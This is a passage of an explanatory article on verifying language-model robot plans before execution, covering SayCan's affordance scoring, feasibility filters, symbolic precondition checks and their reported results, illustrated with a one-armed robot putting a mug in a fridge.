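# Checking language-model plans against simulators and world models before execution

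## What can go wrong with a language model's plan, and what is it checked against?

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has to turn a request such as "put the mug in the fridge" into actions that its motors can attempt. Since 2022 many research groups have used large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, as planners that turn the request into a sequence of steps. Each step names a skill, a short action that the robot can already attempt, such as "pick up the sponge", and separate control software moves the arm and the wheels. This arrangement lets a robot follow requests that no programmer foresaw. However, some plans that read well are impossible for the robot to carry out, and it can carry out others only by breaking something or hurting someone.

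Engineers can catch some of these mistakes before the robot moves by checking the plan, or a single step of it, against a model of the robot and its surroundings. That model may be a list of rules, an estimate of the robot's chance of success, a simulation of the room, or a program that has learned from data to predict the results of actions. The component that accepts or rejects the plan is called the verifier.

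### How a language model produces a plan

A language model builds a text one word at a time, using the probability it assigns to each possible next word given the words so far. To get a plan, a person or program writes a prompt, such as a household task with its list of steps followed by the name of a new task, and the model continues the pattern. Nothing in this computation involves a robot or a room. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the planning method SayCan, points out that such models never observe the physical effects of what they write. In the paper's example, a model asked how a robot would fetch an apple may answer that the robot could go to a shop and buy one. That is a reasonable way to continue the text, but a kitchen robot with a small, fixed set of skills can't use it.

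Later planners received some information about the scene. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) gave its planner a text list of the objects in a room, with their properties and the distances between them. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave camera images from a simulated robot to six vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The six included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Such input can show the planner that the fridge door is shut, but not what the kitchen will look like after the third step of a plan. The planner has to infer that from its training, or another component has to compute it.

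### One mug, one arm and a closed fridge

Suppose a one-armed robot has to put a mug into a closed fridge, a task Gauthier and colleagues used to study how well people predict whether a robot's plan will work. Four facts are enough to describe the situation at any moment: where the robot stands, what its hand holds, whether the door is open, and where the mug is. Such a description is called a state. Each of the robot's skills has preconditions, the facts that must be true before the robot can use it, and effects, the facts it changes.

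Gauthier and colleagues wrote a few simple preconditions for a one-armed robot, which determine the order of its steps. To pick up an object or open a door, the robot must have a free hand and be near the object or door. To put an object into a container, it must be holding the object and be near the container, and the container must be open.

| Step | Mug first | State afterwards | Door first | State afterwards |
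|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to the mug | hand empty, door shut | go to the fridge | hand empty, door shut |
| 2 | pick up the mug | hand holds mug, door shut | open the fridge | hand empty, door open |
| 3 | go to the fridge | hand holds mug, door shut | go to the mug | hand empty, door open |
| 4 | open the fridge | precondition fails: no free hand | pick up the mug | hand holds mug, door open |
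| 5 | | | go to the fridge | hand holds mug, door open |
| 6 | | | put the mug in the fridge | mug in fridge, hand empty, door open |

The sequence of predicted states in each half of the table is a rollout. A plan is a list of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, and a world model is a function T that returns the next state from the current state and an action: sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ). People can write a world model by hand, as rules like those above, or a program can learn one from recorded data. A simulator computes the effects of actions from physical laws or written rules, so it can also serve as T. A plan is feasible if the preconditions of every action aᵢ hold in the state sᵢ and the last state, sₙ, satisfies the goal.

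A robot that has already picked up the mug can still recover by setting it down, opening the door and picking the mug up again. Ahn and colleagues' one-armed robot had to plan around the same limit in a physical kitchen. After taking a bag of chips out of a drawer, it had to put the bag on the counter before it could close the drawer.

Most people would pick up the mug before opening the door. Gauthier and colleagues suspect that people take "pick up" to imply a second hand that can open the door, and that this misled their participants even though they knew the robot had one arm. Planners from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, released in 2025, made similar errors when they had to put a bell pepper into a cooler, although the prompt described a single-armed robot. The models may have learned this habit from human writing, as Gauthier and colleagues suggest, but they did not test that explanation.

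### Three faults, and a fourth thing that is not the plan's fault

The robot cannot carry out a plan that has it pick up the mug first. A plan can also run to its last step and still miss the goal. If the robot sets the mug on top of the fridge, no precondition fails, but the mug stays warm. In the pepper task, Gauthier and colleagues had a separate language model judge the finished plans, and it rejected one because the pepper was on the cooler, not inside it.

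A plan can also cause harm while achieving what the operator literally asked for. In one of the laboratory tasks that Alt designed, the operator asks the robot to put anything that needs to stay cold into the fridge. One of the items is a *Salmonella* culture, and the fridge is for reagents. The robot could put the culture in the fridge using the same skills in the same order as for the mug. Reordering the steps would not make this plan safe, and Alt built the task so that the only safe response is to decline and tell a person. The action is harmful because of what the object is and where it would go. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, express this kind of fact as a danger condition, a statement of the circumstances in which an action causes harm.

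Zhang and colleagues sort plans into infeasible, feasible but unsafe, and feasible and safe. A plan is infeasible if it fails partway or ends in the wrong state. A safe plan must be feasible and also cause no harm during or after execution. A robot that stands still causes no harm, but it has not carried out a safe plan, so a system can score badly on safety just because its plans do not work.

Even a plan with none of these faults leaves the mug on the table if the gripper slips. Ahn and colleagues therefore measured planning and execution separately. Planning succeeded if the chosen skills were right for the instruction, and execution succeeded if the robot then achieved the task. Two of three human raters had to agree on each judgment. On 21 requests that involved a drawer, their system planned correctly every time but completed 33% of the tasks. The planner was PaLM, a Google language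 model from 2022, and the failures came from the software that handled the drawer. Checking the logic of the plans would not have prevented these failures, and a check can account for them only if it includes an estimate of how often the robot's skills work.

### Where a check can sit, and when

Such an estimate can be made for each candidate step. SayCan chooses the next step using an affordance score, the estimated probability that a skill will succeed from the current state. In the mug task, however, the first mistake, "pick up the mug", would score well, because the robot is standing at the table with an empty hand. That step causes a problem only two steps later, at the fridge door.

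A verifier checks the whole plan by running each step in order through a simulator or world model, and it reports where a precondition fails. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built a checker of this type for kitchen plans, with written definitions of 77 actions and 262 objects. It goes through a plan line by line, tests each action's preconditions against the current state, and then updates the state.

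Some errors appear only in the predicted end state. The door-first plan in the table satisfies every precondition and puts the mug where it belongs, but it leaves the fridge open. After the last step, the checker of Lu and colleagues scans the final state for problems like this, such as an appliance that is still on. Gauthier and colleagues give their judging model a list of the differences between the states before and after the plan. But comparing only the start and end states can miss harm along the way. For example, a knife could pass close to someone's face and return to its block, leaving the kitchen unchanged. Gauthier and colleagues allow for a judgement after every step, which takes more computation, and the rules that Alt wrote for the simulated robot check for an unsafe state at any point in the episode.

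The common alternative to checking a plan before execution is to let the robot start, wait for something to fail, and ask the planner for a new plan. This works well for the mug, since the robot finds that it cannot open the door, puts the mug down and continues after a short delay. Lu and colleagues object that this approach assumes the robot will notice a failure because it blocks the current action, and can still put things right. A cake without baking powder breaks the first assumption, because mixing and baking go ahead normally but the cake does not rise. Lu and colleagues call this a latent failure. Unlike prediction, replanning responds to the actual kitchen. If the fridge door sticks, a rollout that assumes a working door will be wrong, and the robot will find out only by pulling. Agia's *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) develops monitors that detect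 an approaching failure while the robot moves, and separate methods that estimate, during planning, the probability that a whole sequence of skills will succeed.

### Planning before language models, and the first tests with them

States, preconditions and effects come from classical planning, a branch of artificial intelligence much older than language models. In classical planning, a programmer describes every action in a formal language, and a search algorithm looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, a survey by Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020), gives a typical definition of picking up an object. The preconditions are that the robot and the object are in the same location and that the hand is empty. The effects are that the object leaves the location and the hand holds it. The number of states grows quickly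 with the size of the problem. The survey's toy kitchen, with one robot, one pizza, one book and four locations, has 600, so the algorithms generate states only as they need them. The search never applies an action whose preconditions fail, so it could not return the mug-first plan if the programmer had written the rule about the free hand.

Written facts of this kind leave out geometry. Garrett and colleagues describe a robot that has to place a pot on a particular burner. The obvious plan is to move to the pot, grasp it, carry it over and put it down. A second computation then has to find numerical values for the grasp, the pot's resting position, and arm paths that hit nothing. If a kettle is on the burner, no such values exist, and the robot needs a different plan that moves the kettle first. Choosing the actions and finding the values together is called task and motion planning. The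 methods that Garrett and colleagues survey assume that actions always have their expected effect, that the robot knows the complete state of the world, and that every object consists of rigid parts of known shape. All of these assumptions soon fail in an ordinary home. A fixed list of objects also doesn't cover what a robot meets there, which is why Gauthier and colleagues chose a language model as their planner.

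A language model's plan is not guaranteed to work. In an early test of language models as planners, *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) prompted models to write plans for 88 household tasks, such as making breakfast. "Zero-shot" means that the models had no further training for these tasks. Each prompt contained one worked example but no information about the home in which the plan would run. The researchers then ran the plans in VirtualHome, a simulated household. They counted a plan as executable if the program could parse it and every step met its preconditions. For example, a robot must open the fridge before it can grab the milk. Human raters judged whether the plan would accomplish the task.

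Of the plans from GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, 7.79% were executable. The figure was 18.07% for a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, a related model for computer code. Yet the raters judged 77.86% of GPT-3's plans correct, compared with 70.05% of the plans that people had written in VirtualHome's restricted format. Most of GPT-3's plans therefore looked correct but could not be executed. Some plans failed because an action was physically impossible, such as reaching into a closed fridge, but many failed because of wording, such as "open TV" where the simulator expected "switch on TV". A weak model could also score higher on executability than a stronger one. The larger version of GPT-2, an older and much smaller system, reached 39.40%, mostly by repeating the example from the prompt whatever the task was.

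To raise executability, Huang and colleagues replaced each step the model wrote with the most similar of the simulator's 47,522 allowed actions, and let the model continue from the corrected step. They also chose a worked example similar to the task. Executability rose to 78.57% for Codex and 73.05% for GPT-3, but correctness fell from 64.87% to 54.88% for Codex and from 77.86% to 66.13% for GPT-3. Some compound instructions had no single equivalent among the allowed actions, and some plans now stopped too early. When Huang and colleagues kept the other changes but stopped replacing steps, Codex's executability fell to 31.49%, which suggests that much of the original problem was wording the simulator didn't recognize.

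GPT-3 and Codex are long out of date, and these percentages are weak evidence of how well planners work in 2026. But the method has a limitation with any model, because it ranks possible next steps without considering the current state of the environment, such as whether the fridge door is open. It scores each allowed action by adding its similarity to the phrase the model wrote and the probability the model gave that phrase.

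## How does SayCan pick a step that the robot can carry out?

The ranking that Huang and colleagues used did not account for the room or the robot. In April 2022, researchers at Google and the robot maker Everyday Robots released SayCan, a method that does. For each skill on a fixed list, SayCan multiplies the language model's estimate that the skill is the right next step ("Say") by an affordance score, which estimates whether the robot can carry out the skill in its current situation ("Can"). The robot carries out the skill with the largest product, and the program then recomputes all the numbers. This repeats until the entry with the largest product is "done".

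### Scoring a list instead of writing a sentence

*Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022), Google's account of the project, compares two language models' free-form replies to a person who had spilled a drink and asked for help. GPT-3 suggested trying a vacuum cleaner. FLAN, a Google model further trained to follow instructions, apologised for the spill.

SayCan's language model writes nothing. A language model can assign a probability to any text, including text that someone else supplies, by multiplying the probabilities of the words, each given the words before it:

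p(w₀, w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₀) × p(w₁ | w₀) × … × p(wₙ | w₀, …, wₙ₋₁)

A program can give the model the request followed by "I would: 1." and compute how probable each of the robot's skills, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the sponge", is as the continuation, so every possible answer is a skill that the robot has. The program then adds the name of the selected skill to the text and scores all the skills again for step 2, so each score takes into account the whole request and the steps already selected.

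Instead of scoring skills, Huang and colleagues let the model write a step and then looked up the most similar skill, which can lose information. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, a person who has just exercised wants a drink and a snack to recover. The model sensibly wrote "find a drink", but the matching program received only those three words and picked "find a coke can". With scoring, the text still includes the request for something to recover with when the model compares water with cola.

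Scoring still depends on the wording of the skill list and the prompt. Ahn and colleagues tested this with FLAN on 50 instructions in a text-only simulator that supplied made-up affordance scores. With no worked examples in the prompt, the system found a correct plan and ended it with "done" for 10% of the instructions. One example raised that to 64%, and the 17 examples in the final prompt raised it to 88%. If the examples mentioned apples too often, the scores for apples went wrong. A misspelling or an "a" in place of "an" in a skill's name could also distort its score.

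### How a reward of 0 or 1 becomes a probability

The affordance score comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. Ahn and colleagues gave a reward of 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 otherwise. A value function Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after the robot takes action a in state s. An action is one small movement of the arm, gripper or base, and a skill consists of many actions.

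If an attempt succeeds with probability P and the only reward is 1 for success, the expected total reward is P, so the value function estimates the chance of success. Reinforcement learning usually also multiplies later rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each time step before they arrive. A certain success T movements away is then worth γᵀ rather than 1. With an illustrative γ of 0.98, a certain success 35 movements away is worth about 0.49.

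Temporal-difference learning is a way of finding these values without waiting for the end of each attempt. After every movement, the program shifts its estimate for the state it has left towards a target computed from the state it has reached:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ × Q(s′, a*)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and a* is the next movement the controller would make. For the last movement of an attempt, the target is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Suppose the robot's fingers are around a sponge and closing them succeeds nine times in ten. The value of closing them settles near 0.9, and the value of the movement before that settles near γ × 0.9. Over many attempts, earlier movements get values in the same way, back to when the robot is still standing in front of the counter. To score a skill before starting it, the program searches for the first movement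 with the highest Q and uses that Q as the score, v(s).

One neural network computes the values for all the skills it has learned. Its inputs are the camera image, the proposed movement, readings such as the gripper's height, and the text of the skill, so "pick up the apple" and "pick up the sponge" can get different values from the same image. Ahn and colleagues trained it for about 100 hours on attempts that 3,000 processors generated in a simulator, and they altered the simulated images to look more like photographs.

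To pick things up, the robot in the kitchen used a different controller from the one this network was trained with. It was trained to imitate people, using 68,000 demonstrations in which operators steered robots and 12,000 successful attempts that robots had made on their own. Ahn and colleagues chose it because it succeeded more often. The affordance score for picking therefore estimates, mostly from simulated practice, how well a controller that the robot did not use would do. That is reasonable if the same objects are easy or hard for both controllers, but the score is not a measured success rate for the controller the robot used.

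Ahn and colleagues also had to adjust the raw values before using them as probabilities, and they chose the adjustments by trial and error, separately for each family of skills.

- For picking up an object, the raw value was usually about 0.2 when the skill was impossible and about 0.5 when it succeeded. The affordance score is (v − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), cut off at 0 and 1. A raw value of 0.35 becomes 0.5.
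- For going to a place or finding an object, the score depends on the distance, with limits of 0 and 100 metres. The formula as printed always equals 1, apparently through a misprint. If the score is meant to fall steadily from 1 to 0 over that range, a counter five metres away gets 0.95.
- For putting an object down, the score is always 1, because the language model had already learned that putting down follows picking up.
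- For "done", the score is always 0.1, so that the program stops when no other skill is promising.

Another rule stops the robot from repeating a skill it has just completed, such as going to the table where it already stands. Only the picking score comes from a learned value function. A program computes the other scores from a distance or a constant, so SayCan's check of what is possible in the room mainly covers whether the robot can grasp a particular object now.

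### Why the two numbers are multiplied

Let ℓ be the text of a skill and s the current state. The quantity of interest is the probability that attempting the skill moves the task forward. An attempt either succeeds or fails, so this probability has two parts:

p(progress) = p(success | s, ℓ) × p(progress | success) + p(failure | s, ℓ) × p(progress | failure)

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill never makes progress, which removes the second part. They also assume that a successful skill makes progress with the probability that the language model gives to its text, p(ℓ | request, steps so far). What remains is the rule

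score(ℓ) = p(success | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | request, steps so far)

Both assumptions are large simplifications. A failed grasp that leaves the sponge in place and one that knocks a glass to the floor both count as no progress, although the second makes the situation worse. A language model's probability for a phrase also depends partly on wording, since each additional word multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1. The product is good enough for ranking skills, but a value of 0.27 does not mean a 27% chance of anything.

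In an example with invented numbers, a person asks the robot to clean up a spill when no sponge is in view. The language model might score "pick up the sponge" at 0.6 and "find a sponge" at 0.3, because the first phrase is closer to what the person wants. The affordance scores might be 0.05 for picking up the sponge and 0.9 for finding one.

| Skill | Language model | Affordance score | Product |
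|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The robot goes to find a sponge. Ahn and colleagues show a real decision of this kind, in which the language model scored picking up the sponge above finding one, but the affordance scores reversed the order. They assumed that object locations were known, so the "find" skill only drove the robot to a stored position.

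Because SayCan multiplies the language model's score by the affordance score, a zero in either one rules out a skill. If the raw value for a pick is 0.2 or lower, the affordance score is exactly 0, so the combined score is 0 however highly the language model rates the skill. This rules out impossible grasps, but it also rules out the correct step when the value function wrongly gives it a low value. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, the robot approached the counter twice, as the language model's scores favoured, but the value function did not register a bag of chips as something the robot could pick up.

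### The mug and the fridge, one step at a time

Suppose the robot also has skills for opening a fridge and putting things into it, and its affordance scores are perfectly accurate. It stands at the table beside the mug with an empty hand, and the fridge is shut. The numbers are again invented.

| Situation | Skill | Language model | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the table, hand empty | pick up the mug | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
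| | go to the fridge | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| at the table, holding the mug | go to the fridge | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| at the shut fridge, holding the mug | open the fridge | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| | put the mug in the fridge | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| | put down the mug | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| | done | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

When the robot is at the table, "pick up the mug" scores much higher than the other skills. No term in SayCan's product refers to any state after the next skill, so the score isn't lowered because the robot will reach the fridge door with its hand full. The language model could have learned from text that a one-armed robot should open doors first, but its score is the only term that could reflect this.

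At the fridge, the affordance scores block both steps the language model favours. "Put down the mug" then has the highest product, though it is only 0.05, and the robot can open the door and finish the task. Counting from the table, the robot uses six skills, the same number as if it had opened the door first, so the mistake adds no extra skills here. But if the language model had given "put down the mug" a score of 0.001, "done" would have had the highest product, and the robot would have stopped in front of the fridge, still holding the mug.

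One instruction in the real trial posed nearly the same problem. The robot stood at a counter holding a can of cola and was asked to put the sponge there, so it had to get rid of the can first. With FLAN as the planner, the raters marked the plan as a failure. This is a single instruction, and the plan may have failed for other reasons, but it shows that a full hand was also a difficulty outside invented examples.

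A robot can undo picking up a mug by setting it down, but scoring one step at a time does not protect against a latent failure such as the missing baking powder, because every step can score well even when the plan will fail. Later methods score a whole sequence of skills.

### The kitchen trials of 2022

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, in an office kitchen and in a mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills. Some instructions named a single skill, and others replaced a noun or verb with a looser phrase, such as "something to quench my thirst". The longest needed ten or more skills. Eleven depended on the robot's starting state, such as whether it was already holding the can it had to move. Members of the public supplied some of the instructions. Raters judged plans and outcomes separately, as in the drawer test.

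In the first trial, the planner chose from only some of the 551 skills that the project proposed for 17 objects. The researchers left out skills such as knocking objects over, which long tasks rarely need, and opening drawers, which was too unreliable. The remaining skills were mostly finding, picking up and putting down 15 objects, and travelling between five locations.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan in two rounds, with FLAN in April 2022 and with PaLM, a much larger model with 540 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), that August. To find out how much the affordance scores contributed, they also tested a version that used only the language model's scores, and another in which the model wrote its steps freely and a program matched each one to the most similar skill.

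| Result | FLAN, April 2022 | PaLM 540B, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, planning success, mock kitchen | 70% | 84% |
| SayCan, execution success, mock kitchen | 61% | 74% |
| SayCan, planning success, real kitchen | 74% (46 instructions) | 81% |
| SayCan, execution success, real kitchen | 65% (46 instructions) | 60% |
| Planning success without affordance scores | 38% | 67% |
| Planning success with free writing, matched to skills | 43% | 74% |

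In the paper's introduction, Ahn and colleagues write that grounding, meaning the use of affordance scores, "nearly doubles" performance. This fits the FLAN round, where planning success rose from 38% to 70%, but not the PaLM round, where it rose from 67% with PaLM's scores alone to 84%. The gain over free writing was smaller, from 74% to 84%. For the PaLM results, Ichter and Hausman write instead that grounding "nearly halves errors". This is correct for the comparison with PaLM's scores alone, where the share of wrong plans fell from 33% to 16%. Compared with free writing, the share fell from 26% to 16%, a cut of less than two fifths.

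The benefit of the check shrank because the planner improved. PaLM made many fewer mistakes of the kind that an affordance score can catch, and it is natural to ask whether a still better model would need the score at all. The eleven instructions that depended on the robot's state give some reason to think it would:

| Planning success on the 11 state-dependent instructions | FLAN | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|
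| SayCan | 64% | 64% |
| without affordance scores | 18% | 18% |
| free writing, matched to skills | 0% | 36% |

Neither model's scores could reflect what the robot was holding or where it stood, because the text did not include that information. PaLM and FLAN each planned two of the eleven instructions correctly without the affordance scores and seven with them. A single instruction changes these percentages by nine points, so the results are weak evidence, but they fit the way the method works. The check itself can also fail. In the FLAN round, Ahn and colleagues traced most of the failures in this group to wrong affordance scores, which a better language model would not fix. A planner in 2026 that receives camera images already has some of the missing information, so the gain from affordance scores in 2022 is a poor guide to the gain today.

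When the instructions replaced verbs with looser ones, FLAN's freely written plans did slightly better than SayCan, succeeding on 13 of 15 instructions compared with 12, because the written steps came in a more consistent order and there were few verbs to confuse. The robot rarely succeeded without the language model. When Ahn and colleagues fed the instructions directly to the robot's controllers, none of the 101 succeeded. Matching each instruction to the closest known command or sequence of commands raised the success rate to 9%, but only requests that needed a single skill succeeded.

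In the FLAN round, Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores. Many of the language model's errors came from stopping too early, for example after bringing one of two items, and this was the main reason only 47% of the longest requests got a correct plan. The model also had trouble with negation, as in a request for something that isn't an apple, and with vague descriptions such as "something with caffeine". Affordance scores cannot correct any of these errors, because they measure only whether the robot can carry out a step, and it can pick up an apple as easily as an orange.

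With PaLM, planning success was 84% in the mock kitchen and 81% in the real one, but execution success fell from 74% to 60%. Of the correctly planned tasks, the robot completed roughly nine in ten in the mock kitchen and three in four in the real one. The robot had learned its skills in the mock kitchen, which probably explains part of the difference. The drawer test was an extreme case of the same gap. An affordance score does not prevent such failures when the correct step is also the difficult one, because it only ranks the options, and the robot takes the best one even if it is poor.

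These trials are good evidence that affordance scores led to better choices of skill in 2022, but weaker evidence of how many impossible actions the scores prevented. Planning success depends on both whether the steps suited the request and whether the robot could take them in its situation, and Ichter and Hausman give no execution rate for either language model working alone. The trials therefore don't measure how often an unchecked planner would have sent the robot to grasp something that wasn't there.

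### What the score leaves out

The robot can use only the skills on its list. In August 2022, Ahn and colleagues enabled it to use drawers by adding the new skills, a value function for each, and an example in the prompt, which is easier than retraining a language model. But someone still has to build every skill, and Ahn and colleagues identify the range and reliability of the skills as the system's main bottleneck.

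The loop also never checks whether a skill worked. After the robot runs a skill, the program adds the skill's name to the text as a completed step. If the sponge slips out of the gripper, the text still lists "pick up the sponge", so "bring it to you" is the likely continuation. Travelling scores well from anywhere in the kitchen and putting down always scores 1, so the robot could finish with "done" without delivering anything. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not easily react when a skill fails despite a high value. Their follow-up work adds success-detector reports, scene descriptions and people's comments to the text.

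SayCan's scores do not account for harm. Ichter and Hausman count the fixed list of skills as a safety benefit because the language model cannot select anything outside it, which does rule out the vacuum cleaner. But the *Salmonella* culture in Alt's laboratory task would have a high affordance score, because it would be about as easy to grasp as a mug. Ahn and colleagues had raters mark attempts in which the robot hit its surroundings or disturbed other objects, and then excluded those attempts from training. This keeps a controller from imitating bad examples, but it also leaves the value function with no low rewards from which to learn that a movement is dangerous. To include harm, the designers would have needed a separate estimate of it or a reward below 0 for damage, and with such a reward the value would no longer be a probability of success.

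Finally, SayCan needs the language model's probability for the text of every skill on its list, at every step. Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can get these probabilities, because the model computes them to generate text. With a model that runs on a company's servers, users can get them only if the interface returns probabilities for text they supply. If it returns only finished text, users can't compute SayCan's product of language-model and affordance probabilities, and must use the version in which the model writes each step freely. Ahn and colleagues point out that this version can't be combined with affordance probabilities, since it produces one sentence and no scores for the alternatives. A program can still reject a written step that the robot can't carry out, because that requires only a yes-or-no answer.

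## How do feasibility filters remove impossible steps?

SayCan scores every skill on its list before each step, which becomes slow when the list is long. Some later methods apply the robot's feasibility score while the language model is still writing the step, and others test the step against written rules. All of these filters take a proposed step and a description or picture of the current state, and return a score or a yes-or-no answer before the robot attempts the step. They do not compute how the robot would move.

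### Scoring the words as the model writes them

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, multiplied the model's probability for each possible next token by a grounding score, usually an estimate of whether the robot could carry out a command that begins this way. The program picks the token w with the largest value of

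p(w | request, text so far) × g(text so far + w, s)

where s is the current state and g is the grounding score. It adds w to the text and repeats until the command is complete.

The grounding score g has to work for unfinished commands. After "pick up", g should be high if the robot can pick up at least one object, and it should fall only once the command names an object the robot can't reach. The controllers that supplied the scores in simulation were therefore trained on partial commands as well as complete ones.

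The planner in the simulated tests was InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. In long mazes with vague instructions, grounding raised the success rate from 54% to 78%. Adding beam search, which keeps several partly written commands instead of only the best one, raised it to 88%. In easy mazes the planner succeeded 96% of the time without grounding. The method also needs little computation, because the amount doesn't grow with the number of skills. In a direct comparison, SayCan processed about 114 times as many tokens as the simplest version of Grounded Decoding, but it succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 50% for that version and 60% for Grounded Decoding with beam search.

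The team also used the physical kitchen robot from the SayCan trials. An object detector supplied the grounding score, which affected only a short preliminary text in which the planner worked out which object the person meant. SayCan's scoring then chose the skills. Planning success rose from 33% to 58% on requests that named no object, such as "bring me a fruit", and stayed at 85% on requests that named one. The kitchen results therefore show better choices of object but provide little evidence about impossible steps.

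### Adding a score for what comes later

An affordance score ignores everything after the next skill. Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023), in *SayCanPay*, added a third factor for this:

score(a) = Say(a) × Can(a) × Pay(a)

Say is the language model's probability for step a, Can estimates whether the step's preconditions hold, and Pay estimates how much the step helps reach the goal. The language model proposes several candidate steps, and two small neural networks compute the Can and Pay factors. The program writes the whole plan before anything moves. Its stronger version keeps three partial plans at a time, extends each with six candidates, and keeps the three with the best average score.

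Both small networks were trained on several hundred correct plans per type of task. Pay's training target is 1 for the last step of a correct plan and is multiplied by δ for each step before that. δ plays the same role as γ in SayCan. The target is 0 for steps from unrelated plans. With δ = 0.6, as in one of the paper's examples, the first step of the six-step door-first mug plan would have a target of about 0.08.

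For Can, the network learned to tell the correct plan's next step from a few wrong ones, some of which came from other points in the same plan. In the mug plan, "go to the mug" is the third step, so it could serve as a wrong example at the start, even though the robot could do it then. The Can score therefore reflects both whether a step is possible and whether a good planner would take it next. This could help with the fridge, since a network trained on plans that open the door first might learn to prefer that step, but it makes the score a poor measure of feasibility alone.

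Hazra and colleagues counted how many of 100 plans reached the goal in each simulated environment. With beam search and Vicuna, an open model from 2023 with 13 billion parameters, the results were:

| Task | Say | Say × Can | Say × Can × Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi puzzle | 54 | 68 | 70 |
| Blocks into bowls | 52 | 52 | 56 |
| Fetching objects through locked doors | 72 | 94 | 94 |
| Household tasks in VirtualHome | 48 | 52 | 53 |

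Can produced most of the gain in success, and Pay mainly shortened the plans. In the blocks task, adding Pay to Say × Can raised the number of plans that were both correct and as short as the expert's from 42 to 56 out of 100.

A filter can't select a step that the language model never proposes. To measure this limit, Hazra and colleagues replaced the language model with a program that always offered the right step alongside two wrong ones. When they scored steps using only Say × Can and kept one plan at a time, the number of successful plans in VirtualHome rose from 49 to 60 out of 100. The other 40 failed even though the right step was always available.

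### Training a scorer on actions that failed

*CWM* (Banerjee, February 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, to score actions by contrasting one that works with many that don't. The actions came from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks. CWM stands for "contrastive world model", but the model scores actions and doesn't predict the next state, so it is not a world model in the sense used here.

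Let f(s, a) be the score of action a in state s, a⁺ an action that works and aᵢ⁻ the wrong ones, up to 16 per example. Training reduces

loss = −log( exp(f(s, a⁺)/τ) / [exp(f(s, a⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(s, aᵢ⁻)/τ)] )

with τ = 0.6. If there is one wrong action and it scores the same as the right one, the loss is 0.69. If it scores two points lower, the loss is only 0.035. Training therefore concentrates on wrong actions that the model still scores nearly as high as the right one. A second term adds a penalty when the average gap is below two points.

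Some of the wrong training actions did nothing, such as pushing an object that can't move, and the simulator rejected others. The wrong actions most similar to the right ones came from other tasks, such as heating water when the task calls for cooling it. For the test, Banerjee also made even more similar ones by changing a single word, so that "heat the water" became "cool the water". The comparison model was trained on the same data, but to label each action separately as valid or invalid. The table gives the share of the 605 test cases in which each model ranked the right action first.

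| Wrong actions in the test | Cases | CWM | Separate labels | No training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refused by the simulator | 225 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 68.9% |
| taken from another task | 306 | 95.4% | 92.2% | 85.9% |
| one word changed | 74 | 93.2% | 86.5% | 48.6% |
| all | 605 | 96.0% | 93.6% | 75.0% |

Training on failures clearly helped, but the evidence for the contrastive method is weaker. Its largest lead was five cases out of 74, in the last category. The two training methods tied in the first category, the only one made up entirely of actions that the simulator refused. A robot that can heat water can often cool it too, so the other categories partly test whether an action suits the task.

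Banerjee then ran the scorer during live tasks, where it ranked all the actions that ScienceWorld listed as valid at each step. On familiar types of task, the expert's action ranked first at 14.5% of steps and in the top ten at 60.2%. A filter that kept only the top ten actions would have removed the expert's action at about 40% of steps, though another action might sometimes have worked. On unfamiliar tasks, CWM ranked the expert's action in the top ten at 49.6% of steps, and the comparison model did so at 49.0%.

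Banerjee's case for CWM on unfamiliar tasks rests on a "safety margin", which is the expert action's score minus the best score among the other actions and does not measure harm. The margin was −2.39 for CWM and −3.96 for the comparison model. The comparison model also spread its scores more widely in the 605-case test, so part of the difference may come from scale. Every action in the live test was already valid, so the test couldn't show whether CWM removes impossible ones. Banerjee left task completion to future work, so the expected 30–40% cut in invalid actions is a hypothesis.

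### Testing written preconditions line by line

A symbolic check uses the preconditions and effects of classical planning instead of a learned score, usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file defines the actions, and another lists the objects, the goal and the facts that are true at the start. The checker goes through the plan line by line, as the one in *SIMMER* does, and stops at the first false precondition.

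The table shows the mug-first plan checked against the rules for the one-armed robot. After the failure at line 4, the table continues with a repaired ending.

| Line | Preconditions tested | Facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. go to the mug | none | near mug, hand empty, fridge shut |
| 2. pick up the mug | near mug: true; hand empty: true | near mug, holding mug, fridge shut |
| 3. go to the fridge | none | near fridge, holding mug, fridge shut |
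| 4. open the fridge | near fridge: true; hand empty: **false** | rejected |
| 4. (new) put down the mug | holding mug: true | near fridge and mug, hand empty, fridge shut |
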